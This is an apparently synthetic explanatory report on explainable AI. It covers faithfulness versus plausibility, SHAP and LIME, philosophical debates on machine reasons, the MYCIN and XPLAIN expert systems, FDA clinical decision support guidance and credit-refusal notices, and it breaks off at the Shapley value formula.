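# Explainable AI that gives reasons for its outputs: how such systems are designed and how their explanations are tested

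## What it means to give a reason for an AI output

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research on AI systems that give people some account of their outputs. The account can be a rule, a list of weighted factors, a source, a series of written steps or a proof. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) traces the abbreviation to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for proposals on systems that people could understand and trust. Many accurate systems are black boxes. An engineer can inspect every number inside one, but there are far too many to make sense of, and hardly any means anything on its own. Banks and hospitals still use such systems, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require them to tell people something about the logic of automated decisions.

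### One refused loan

Tajouri and colleagues use a lender as their running example. The lender's model, trained on past borrowers, estimates the probability that each applicant will fail to repay. The lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above a set threshold. Suppose it refuses an applicant who earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job and has recently defaulted twice, and she asks why.

A data scientist might answer by describing the computation. SHAP is a widely used method of feature attribution, which means that it gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. It splits the model's output f(x) into a sum,

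f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ,

where φ₀ is the model's average output over the data and φᵢ is the contribution of feature i. In the example the average is 0.4, the low income adds 0.2, the two defaults add 0.3 and the stable job takes away 0.1. The total is 0.8, which is over the threshold.

That will not satisfy someone who wonders whether the refusal is right. The lender might tell her that her debts exceed 45 percent of her income, and that it makes no loans above that ratio because credit rules exist to keep people from borrowing more than they can repay. If she doubts the facts, it helps her most to have the dates of the two missed payments and the names of the creditors, which she can check against her bank statements in a few minutes.

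Different standards apply to these answers. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and it is the standard for the sum of SHAP values. *Support* is the degree to which the stated reason, if true, shows that the output is right, and it is the standard for the 45 percent rule. *Verifiability* is the degree to which the recipient can use the explanation to determine whether the output is correct, with less effort than solving the task alone. Fok and Weld based their theory of when explanations help people make decisions on verifiability. The literature has no settled name for information that comes with an output and helps its recipient judge whether the output is right, so this report uses "validating reason" as a working label.

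An explanation can have any one of these properties and lack the others. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) mentions an image classifier that labels a photograph "wolf" because there is snow in it. The explanation "because of the snow" is perfectly faithful, but it hardly supports the label. It doesn't help a person who cannot tell a wolf from a husky work out which animal is in the picture, though it does give them good grounds to distrust the classifier.

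Suppose the lender's letter also says that, in its confidential records, four in ten people with this income and history default. If true, that is a decent reason not to lend, so it supports the decision. But the model may have based its score on the postcode instead, and the applicant cannot see the records to check the claim.

An explanation can be verifiable even if it neither supports the output nor describes how the system produced it. Suppose a separate program fills in a loan refusal letter, which tells the applicant that her repayments would be 300 euros a month, that she earns 900, and that the lender's limit is 45 percent of income. The figures are all true, but they count against the refusal, since 300 is only a third of 900, and she can check this with a single division. In mathematics, explanations are often verifiable and fully support the output without describing how the system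 produced it. For example, if a program reports that 8,633 is not prime and prints 89 × 97 beside the answer, anyone can verify the result by multiplying, but the factorization doesn't show how the program found the factors.

In the lending case, a refusal can be right by the lender's policy and still be a mistake about the applicant. Nobody knows at the time whether the applicant would have repaid, and the refusal removes the chance to find out. The same problem arises wherever a system predicts something that its own output helps to prevent.

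### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

People also tend to judge an explanation by whether it convinces them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this plausibility and distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Their example is a model with an extra component that writes a reason for each decision. Engineers train the component on explanations that people wrote, so it learns to produce similar text, but nothing in its training ties that text to what the model did. Its explanations are therefore likely to be plausible but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

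Jacovi and Goldberg call it dangerous to conflate plausibility with faithfulness. Where an explanation has legal consequences, they think a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. A reader who finds an explanation implausible will at least keep asking questions. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they define a plausible interpretation more precisely as one that convinces people of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct and whether or not the interpretation is faithful. They conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue, because persuading people serves the explainer and not the person who has to decide.

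Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, still treats faithfulness and plausibility as separate dimensions of quality and adds utility, meaning whether the explanation helps users reach their goal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts another of Jacovi and Goldberg's points, that faithfulness comes in degrees, and insists that any test of it must be able to refute the explanation. For instance, an explanation that stays the same after someone scrambles the model's weights cannot be about that model. Asking readers whether the explanation makes sense would not reveal this.

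Some builders try to secure faithfulness in advance. A model is *interpretable by design* if it computes its prediction from parts that its builders intended people to read. Tajouri and colleagues give a scoring formula for loans:

score = 0.5 × recent defaults − 0.3 × credit history − 0.2 × income.

The lender refuses when the score passes the threshold. The formula is the decision procedure, so reading it out describes the real process. A *post-hoc explanation* is produced afterwards, for a model that was not designed to be readable. SHAP values for a neural network are one example. Another common method, LIME, slightly changes the applicant's data many times, records the black box's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. This formula is a stand-in for the model around one applicant, and whether it describes the model accurately has to be tested.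 Even an interpretable design has limits. The scoring formula above could be wrong about who repays, and an applicant who reads it may not understand why income should weigh less than credit history.

### Explanation and justification

Tajouri and colleagues distinguish explanation from justification, which are often conflated in everyday talk. They define an *explanation* as a factual, historical account of the characteristics of the process that led to a decision. It succeeds when the recipient understands. A *justification* gives reasons meant to establish that the decision is legitimate, reasons that the person affected could find acceptable. A lender who tells a rejected applicant "Your income is below the threshold" has explained the refusal, but the applicant can still fairly ask who chose the threshold and why she should accept it. To answer her, the lender has to appeal to something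 like a policy of not exposing borrowers to debts they cannot afford.

Hénin and Le Métayer, whose work Tajouri and colleagues discuss, had drawn a similar distinction earlier. They hold that a justification must refer to a norm outside the system, such as a statute or an ethical principle. Tajouri and colleagues disagree that an external norm is necessary. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman to treat justification as an argument with a particular person that aims at that person's reasoned agreement.

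Tajouri and colleagues' main case is admission to French universities. Since 2018 applicants have gone through Parcoursup, a national platform that matches students to courses with the Gale–Shapley algorithm, a well-understood procedure for stable matching. The ministry can explain the algorithm and show that its use complies with the law, but rejected applicants still lodge around 23,000 appeals a year with the regional authorities. According to Tajouri and colleagues, few of these applicants dispute the platform's legality; they believe that a good student deserves a place on the course of her choice. Explaining the algorithm or citing the law doesn't address that belief, so a correct explanation can fail completely as a justification. Universities often answer with standard letters, because the head of one programme may receive between 500 and 1,000 requests in a short period.

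They also worry about the reverse failure. An employer might use software to reject every candidate from outside one affluent district and say that it hires locally to strengthen the community. People may accept that reason, though it may hide the real one, which is to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. A justification in their sense differs from support because they measure it by whether the recipient agrees with it. Agreement is mainly evidence that the reason is plausible, and does not settle whether the reason shows the decision to be right.

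### Should a system give its own reasons?

Baum and colleagues want AI systems to give reasons so that someone can be held responsible for the decision. They imagine Herbert, a personnel manager, who follows a hiring system's advice and rejects April, a Black woman. The advice results from a bias against Black women, but the system is officially accredited and Herbert has no reason to suspect bias. On a common view in moral philosophy, people are responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, so perhaps nobody is to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

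In a second version, Herbert has already put April among his top three when the system leaves her out. Her grades at Yale, her work abroad and a useful foreign language give him good but not conclusive reasons for his choice. The system may be biased, or it may have detected a pattern he missed, that people with exactly these qualifications soon leave for better jobs. He cannot tell which is true, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the system or overrules it. When he and the system agree, its advice adds nothing. The advice is useful only when they disagree, and that is when he needs to know what it is based on. Baum and colleagues grant that relying on track records sometimes works, but Herbert and the system may have equally good records, and in hiring it is hard to establish what anyone's record is.

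They argue that Herbert needs the system's *motivating reasons*, the considerations on which it relied, whether or not they are true. He can then compare these with the *normative reasons*, the facts that count for or against hiring April. They deliberately apply the term "motivating reasons" to machines in a thin sense, to mean information that plays a certain role in determining the output. They acknowledge that a neural network may have no decision process of the relevant sort, or may have one that researchers can't reach or that no human could follow. They suggest approximating the system with a simpler one, much as LIME does, and reading the reasons off the simpler system.

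Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that present methods do not give a model's reasons for its outputs, because neither of the two main families of philosophical views about explaining actions by reasons fits black-box models. On the first view, reasons are causal or dispositional states, and it is unclear how a black-box model's states could amount to taking something to count in favour of a decision. On the second, reasons are what makes a decision look sensible from the decider's own point of view, which requires recognisable concerns and beliefs that Graff argues black-box models lack. He recommends the term "causal explanations" instead, and warns that talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely on systems too much.

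Much of this dispute is about terminology. If Herbert learned which inputs moved April's score, he would be much better off, whatever philosophers call that information. But Baum and colleagues argue that a bare causal statement is not enough. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and Herbert learns that the system would have recommended April without the bribe. The bribe may have counted against April as a sign of bad character, or it may only have cancelled the credit she would otherwise get for Yale, or both. Herbert might agree with one of these reasons and reject the other, but he can't tell from the counterfactual which applied.

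*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that human and machine decisions are not equally opaque. This challenges defenders of AI systems that give reasons, who often say that people simplify their explanations too and aren't expected to give a full account of their neurons.

Others would stop looking for the system's own reasons and aim for justifiability, an account of why the decision is correct. They see transparency about the process as at best an indirect way to show this. They would have a second model write an argument for each recommendation, even if the first model reached it differently. Their best argument is that a system may rely on a poor proxy. If a hospital's software ranks patients by expected medical spending, a completely transparent account of how it estimates spending doesn't show whether the patients at the top are those who most need care. But a second model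 that writes an argument for every output will also write one for the wrong outputs. Advocates of the proposal reply that people are better at spotting mistakes in someone else's argument than at constructing a sound one from nothing, an empirical claim on which the whole proposal depends.

A more radical view is that people using AI for high-stakes decisions can do without explanations so long as the system is accurate. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, presents this view and then argues against it. Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor may trust a recommended dose of chemotherapy because the system is reliable. London points out that medicine has often used treatments that worked in ways nobody could explain, and that preferring readable but less accurate systems means fewer patients are diagnosed correctly. Krishnan adds that auditors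 can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes without looking inside the system.

Buijsman responds to them by their own standard, the quality of outcomes. In most high-stakes settings a person uses the system's output to make the decision, so the decision can be less accurate than the system. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI was right 86 percent of the time. People scored 55.5 percent without its help and 53.9 percent with it, largely because they kept their first answer in 72 percent of the cases where the AI disagreed. In Dell'Acqua's study of 181 professional recruiters, those helped by an 85 percent accurate system did worse than those helped by a 75 percent accurate one, apparently because they stopped making an effort. Buijsman also argues that an applicant who accepts the facts but disagrees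 with the reasoning cannot challenge it if no one can say what it was.

Buijsman's argument is weakest on whether explanations solve any of these problems. He concedes that when experimenters gave people feature scores or counterfactuals, performance improved little or not at all. He thinks these methods leave the system as opaque as before, since people who saw the explanations were no better at predicting its outputs either. This may be correct, but it also discounts most of the evidence that researchers have gathered, and he can cite only a handful of studies in support of explanations, some of which tailored them to make checking easier. His practical conclusion, more modest than his title, is that the final decision must be explainable, and that a person can often explain it without reference to the AI if the AI only assists and does not produce a decision for them to approve. Karlan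 and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, are more sceptical still and argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

### How researchers test explanations

The best-known official standard is *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It proposes four principles for any system that has to be explainable. *Explanation* requires the system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. *Meaningful* requires that the intended recipients understand the explanation. *Explanation accuracy* requires that the explanation correctly reflect how the system generated the output. *Knowledge limits* requires the system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it has sufficient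 confidence in its output. For example, a bird species classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it finds no bird.

Explanation accuracy is another name for faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from decision accuracy because a system can correctly explain how it reached a wrong answer. They also note that it is in tension with meaningfulness, since a full account may be unreadable for a layperson and a short one leaves things out. None of the four principles requires support, meaning that the reasons, if true, show the output to be right. A person can understand an explanation without being able to use it to check the output. A lender could therefore satisfy all four principles and still leave an applicant unable to tell whether it had made a mistake.

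Most of the field tests explanations using a scheme from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Its guiding rule is that the evaluation should match the claimed contribution. *Application-grounded* evaluation has real users do the real task. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the example of having doctors make diagnoses with a diagnostic system's help and comparing their performance with a reasonable baseline. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), experimenters may ask participants to choose the better of two explanations, to predict the model's output from an input and its explanation, or to say what change to the input would alter the output. *Functionally grounded* evaluation needs no people. The researcher computes a formal measure that stands in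 for quality, such as the number of rules in a model. This suits early work and cases where experiments on people would be unethical or impractical.

The right test depends on the property being tested, so the levels do not form a simple ranking from worse to better. A researcher can test faithfulness without recruiting participants, by removing a factor that supposedly mattered and checking whether the output changes. This kind of computation cannot establish that an explanation is verifiable, because verifiability depends on what a recipient can do with the explanation and how much effort that takes.

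Researchers rarely test explainable AI with people, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team worked with a professional librarian for three months, and their search of Scopus, a large database of publications, returned 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 contained terms that suggested human testing. The team read the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found a human study of some kind in 128, or 0.7 percent of the 18,254.

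The widely circulated figure of 0.7 percent of papers testing with people is best read as a minimum, because the filter behind it searched only titles and abstracts. It looked for words such as "human" or "user" directly before words such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It therefore missed papers that describe their experiment only in the body, and papers whose abstracts mention a "user study" but none of the listed phrases, because "study" was not a search term. Suh and colleagues answer that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7 percent of papers would have tested with people, but they did not measure the actual error by reading a sample of the rejected papers. An earlier survey that they cite, by Nauta and colleagues, covered 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five evaluated with users. The two surveys selected papers differently,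 so their numbers do not contradict each other.

The findings from the papers that the team did read are more reliable. All 237 on-topic papers used terms for human testing in the title or abstract, but 109 contained no human evaluation. Some of these papers argued that a method explainable by design doesn't need one. Of the 128 that did have one, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and many recruited students when the intended users were doctors or pilots. Many also asked participants questions like "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", which measure plausibility.

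## Clinical advice that shows its basis, from MYCIN to present American law

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious infections. The program asked the doctor questions about a patient, worked out which organisms were probably responsible and recommended drugs and doses. At any point the doctor could type a short command to see which rule it was applying. Scott, Clancey and colleagues write in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that the builders added this feature because experts and non-experts alike are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. But a doctor may accept advice without checking it, so acceptance alone would not show that the explanations helped anyone catch a mistake.

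### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

The builders wrote their medical knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. A simplified rule reads:

IF the organism is gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it grows without oxygen,
THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

("Gram-negative" is one of two results of a standard laboratory stain, and *Bacteroides* is a group of gut bacteria.) Computer scientists call these production rules. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) assessed how well such rules suit a program that must work as a consultant.

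MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, starting from a question and looking for rules that could answer it. To identify an organism from a blood culture, for example, MYCIN collected the rules whose THEN part named an organism and tried them in turn. To use the rule above, it needed the organism's stain, its shape and whether it grew without oxygen, so each of these became a goal of its own. If other rules could settle one of them, MYCIN tried those rules in the same way, and otherwise it asked the doctor. It didn't normally stop at the first rule that succeeded, because several rules could each add some evidence for the same organism. The builders chose backward chaining because no single finding gave the program a short list of possible organisms to start from.

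The 0.6 in the rule is a certainty factor. The University of Texas' *Certainty Factor Meaning* describes the scale for EMYCIN, a general-purpose version of MYCIN without the medical rules. The scale runs from −1 (definitely false) through 0 (no information, or evidence that cancels out) to +1 (definitely true), and each factor is a measure of belief minus a measure of disbelief. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's designers, argued that ordinary probabilities, which run from 0 to 1, don't support the way doctors rule things out.

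When a rule has several conditions, MYCIN takes the certainty of the weakest one and multiplies it by the rule's own factor. If the stain and the shape are certain but the laboratory is only 0.8 sure that the organism grows without oxygen, the rule contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If all three findings are certain, it contributes the full 0.6. Now suppose that a second rule, about infections that enter the blood through the gut, contributes 0.5 for the same organism. MYCIN combines two positive factors x and y as

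x + y(1 − x),

which here gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule closes half of the gap that the first one left below certainty. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total can never pass 1.

*Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that the original definition of the factors is inconsistent with the formulas that MYCIN used to combine them. It redefines them as transformations of the likelihood ratio λ, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive factor can be defined as 1 − 1/λ, so 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 2.5 and 0.5 to a ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios gives 5, and 1 − 1/5 is 0.8, the same answer as MYCIN's formula. A likelihood ratio measures only how far the evidence should move an earlier estimate, so a factor of 0.8 does not mean an 80 percent chance. If 1 in 100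 such patients had *Bacteroides* to begin with, a ratio of 5 would raise the probability to only about 5 percent. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. If two rules draw on the same fact, multiplying their ratios counts it twice.

### Asking WHY and HOW

When MYCIN prompted a doctor for a fact, such as whether the organism grew without oxygen, she could type WHY instead of answering. The program then displayed its current goal, which was to identify the organism, and the fact already established, that the organism was a gram-negative rod. It also displayed the rule it was applying, that if such an organism also grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence for *Bacteroides*. If she typed WHY again, MYCIN showed the rule one step up the chain that required the organism's identity, for instance one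 about which organisms the treatment has to cover. Randall Davis, who developed the facility, had the program record its reasoning as a tree, so that a doctor could repeat WHY until she reached the topmost goal.

HOW works in the opposite direction, from a conclusion back to its basis. If the doctor asks HOW about MYCIN's statement that the organism is a rod, the program replies that she entered this herself or names the rule it used to conclude it. She can then ask HOW about that rule's conditions, and repeat the question until she reaches facts that someone typed in.

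These explanations are faithful because MYCIN produces them from its record of the rules it applied. If an engineer deleted the *Bacteroides* rule, the 0.6 it contributed would disappear from the conclusion. The explanations are also partly verifiable. A doctor can check the findings against the patient's chart and notice a wrongly entered stain. She can also reject a rule that conflicts with what she knows. But MYCIN was meant to help doctors who knew less about infections than the rules' authors, and those doctors have little to compare a rule with.

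### A blinded test of the advice

In an early trial, specialists judged MYCIN's advice on bacteria in the blood. The results were encouraging but hard to interpret, because the specialists were not blinded and disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a better test, on choosing drugs for acute meningitis before the organism is identified.

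A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three could be viral. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student each received a written summary of every case and prescribed treatment. The human prescribers could consult any book and had no time limit. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

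Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on managing meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the specialists did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. Each specialist first wrote down their own treatment, then classed each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The first two classes count as acceptable here.

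| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most specialists, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

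MYCIN ranked first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues report a statistically significant difference across all ten prescribers, who included a student whose prescriptions the specialists approved less than a third of the time. They also acknowledge that ten cases is a small sample. The study strongly supports the conclusion that MYCIN was about as good as Stanford's specialists, but not the claim that it was better.

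The doctors who treated the patients never missed a treatable organism either, but they did so by prescribing broadly. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN was more selective, which sometimes counted against it. In all three cases where it failed to get approval from a majority of the eight specialists, it had prescribed penicillin alone. In one of these, a case of meningococcal meningitis, four of the specialists had also prescribed penicillin alone, while the other four had added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

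The specialists saw only prescriptions, and none of them saw a rule or typed WHY, so the trial tested MYCIN's advice but not its explanations. At the end of their article, Yu and colleagues list the program's ability to justify its recommendations among other features that might help a doctor. They also leave open whether practising physicians would accept the program and how it would affect patients.

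### The missing medical reason

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN's explanations, later tried to teach students with its rules, using a tutoring program named GUIDON. He found that a student could follow a rule without learning why anyone should believe it. His best-known example, in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), is a rule about tetracycline, an antibiotic:

IF the patient is under eight years old,
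THEN do not prescribe tetracycline.

If a doctor asks why MYCIN rejected tetracycline for a six-year-old, the child's age and the rule against giving the drug to young children are a faithful answer, because that rule did exclude the drug. But the program doesn't contain the medical reason for the rule, which is that tetracycline collects in growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth.

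The missing reason matters most when the rule gives the wrong answer. If a child has a life-threatening infection that no other available drug will treat, stained teeth are a much smaller harm than the untreated infection, but a doctor has to know the reason for the rule to see this. The reason also helps a doctor see why pregnant women should avoid tetracycline, although the rule covers only young children.

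Clancey argues that many of MYCIN's rules compress an underlying account of disease, so only that account, which he calls support knowledge, can justify them. The rules also hide strategy, the reasons for doing things in a certain order. For example, one meningitis rule applies to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition is there mainly to keep MYCIN from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic, but in the printed rule it looks like another medical criterion.

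Davis had pointed out the limitation earlier. According to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, MYCIN translated every WHY into a question about which rule contained the current goal and what that rule would conclude. Davis noted that the program lacked the knowledge to answer a WHY that meant anything else, such as a request for the grounds of the rule. In later notes, Clancey recalls that by late 1978 he was concentrating on the new meningitis rules, which Yu and Fagan had largely written. He was struggling to make sense of these rules, even though that part of the program did well in the blinded trial.

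### XPLAIN and the reasons behind the code

Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), traced the problem to how people write programs. A programmer needs the reasons for a step only while writing it, and the finished code runs without them. A system that explains itself by translating its code, or a trace of its execution, into English can therefore describe what it did but cannot show that this was reasonable. The programmer could attach a prewritten explanation to every step, but nothing ties that text to the code, so it may become false when someone changes the code.

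Swartout's remedy was to have a computer write the advisory program and keep a record of the derivation. He tested this on a program from MIT and Tufts that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly excessive amounts. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, started from a model of the facts, such as which conditions cause which effects in the heart, and a set of general principles for treating patients. One principle, for drug poisoning, is that if a finding and the drug both make the same dangerous effect more likely, the program should check for the finding and lower the dose if it is present.

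The factual model records that high blood calcium makes heart muscle more prone to fire on its own, that digitalis does the same, and that this can lead to a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. XPLAIN's program writer matches these facts to the principle and produces a step that checks the patient's calcium and reduces the dose if it is high. Since low potassium has a similar effect on the heart, the same principle yields a second step for potassium. When a doctor asks why the program is requesting the calcium level, XPLAIN uses its record of how it derived the step to give the causal chain. A MYCIN-style trace would have given only the instruction to lower the dose when calcium is high.

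XPLAIN's answer is still faithful, because it reports the derivation that produced the step, and it also gives medical grounds for the step. Swartout calls this "justifying" the step, whether or not the doctor agrees. But if a causal claim in the model is false, XPLAIN will derive a bad step from it and then give a convincing justification for that step. The doctor can still check more than she could with a bare rule, because she can look up whether calcium has this effect. The method also requires someone to write down the causes before the program exists. A model that learns its weights from patient records has no such derivation.

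### Independent review in American law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as one. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some of this software out of the category. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not process medical images or signals, such as X-rays, heart traces or continuous glucose readings.
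2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a practice guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
4. Its purpose is to enable the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

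The fourth criterion makes the display of reasons part of a legal test. FDA explains how it interprets the test in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29. That guidance replaced a January 6 version, which had revised guidance from 2022. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision keeps many of the 2022 policies. The guidance does not bind developers, who may satisfy the statute in other ways.

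For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- **Purpose:** what the software is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients.
- **Inputs:** the information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have.
- **Logic:** a plain-language summary of the approach, for example an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning.
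- **Data:** a description of the data behind the software that lets clinicians judge whether their own patients resemble the people in it.
- **Validation:** the results of clinical studies, including any groups for which performance varies widely or nobody has tested it.
- **The patient:** relevant facts about the individual case, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.
- **Sources:** the guidelines, with a date or version, or the published literature on which the advice rests.

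FDA expects this background even if the software is complex or proprietary. One of its examples is a program that lists treatments for kidney failure. The output shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline, which is roughly what HOW did in MYCIN. The clinician also learns which guideline it is, and the guideline describes how it was developed and which clinical studies support it. Clancey could not find this kind of backing in MYCIN's rules.

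### A drug alert and a sepsis score

Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that interacts badly with one her patient already takes, and an alert appears. FDA lists such alerts among the functions that meet the first three criteria, provided that they draw on current drug labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. It says the alert should link directly to a trusted source, such as DailyMed, a public database of drug labels. If the alert names both drugs, describes the danger and gives the link, the doctor can check the medication list and read the warning in a minute or two. She still has to decide whether the benefit is worth the risk for this patient, but she has what she needs to question the alert, so it would probably meet the fourth criterion too. Another of FDA's examples is software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a form of digitalis. The modern alert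 can cite a source for that warning instead of deriving it from a causal model, as XPLAIN could.

Some hospitals run software that computes a risk score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the patient's record and sounds an alarm. FDA treats such an alarm as a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision, which leaves the clinician too little time to review anything. The alarm would remain a device even if its developer published every weight in the model. According to National Law Review, the 2026 revision moved most of the concern about urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, so FDA now treats lack of time mainly as an obstacle to review.

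A program can fail the fourth criterion because it is opaque, even when the clinician has plenty of time. FDA gives the example of a program that suggests follow-up after a routine mammogram, which its developer trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The program fails because it does not adequately disclose which information it takes from the record, and it does not reveal the key variables behind a recommendation or whether the developer tested it on separate data. A second program, which ranks treatments for depression, discloses its inputs but still fails because the clinician cannot read the full studies or see which of them best match the patient. An opaque sepsis score that only helped to plan follow-up visits would fail for similar reasons. FDA can regulate a program as a device if it fails the criterion, but failing does not ban it.

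It is less clear what would happen if the developer of an opaque score added a list of SHAP values. The list would name the key variables, which the mammogram program did not do. But FDA's recommendations include no test of whether the displayed variables produced the output, and a clinician who learns that a patient's age added 0.2 to a score still has no medical reason to believe the score.

FDA might regulate some of MYCIN's advice today but not all of it. The agency gives the example of software that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But acute meningitis can kill within hours, so advice on treating it before the laboratory has identified the organism would probably be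 too urgent to meet the fourth criterion, however clearly MYCIN displayed its rules.

### Whether clinicians carry out the review

The statute's fourth criterion depends on what the software is intended to make possible, so a developer can meet it even if users never open the supporting material. FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which can lead clinicians to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. To support this warning, it cites only a 2004 conference paper on decisions made under time pressure. It cites no study of how often clinicians review the basis of a recommendation when they have time, or of whether those who do catch more errors.

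The MYCIN trial cannot supply that evidence, because its specialists never saw the program's reasons. Better evidence comes from experiments, such as the trial described below in the section on heat maps, that give clinicians AI advice, some of it wrong, and record what they decide. The time clinicians spend on the review also needs measuring. In one of FDA's examples, software ranks chemotherapy drugs and gives the clinician the full report of every study it relied on, with a brief summary of each study's strength. An oncologist could use this material to check the ranking, but reading all the reports might take her longer than choosing a drug by herself. FDA recommends putting the most relevant information first to avoid overload, and says that in some cases developers may need to test with users whether their design meets the criterion.

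## Reasons for refusing credit

American law entitles a refused loan applicant to reasons, even though she has no training in credit scoring and never sees the lender's model. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify her of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, the notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Lenders used to get these reasons from simple scorecards, but many now have to extract them from machine-learning models.

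### From the score to the letter

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan from a lender that requires a score of 620. For simplicity, the lender's model uses only two factors, debt and credit history. She owes $9,000 on her credit cards and has missed two payments in the past year. The model scores her at 520, and the lender refuses the loan.

To find out how much each factor contributed, the lender can compute Shapley values, the basis of the SHAP method. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. For a credit score, a program starts from the average score and reveals the applicant's facts to the model one at a time. It records how far each fact moves the score, repeats this for every possible order of the facts, and takes the average. In symbols, the contribution of feature i is

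φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. Here n is the number of features, and v(S) is the average score when the model receives the applicant's own values for the features in S and other people's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

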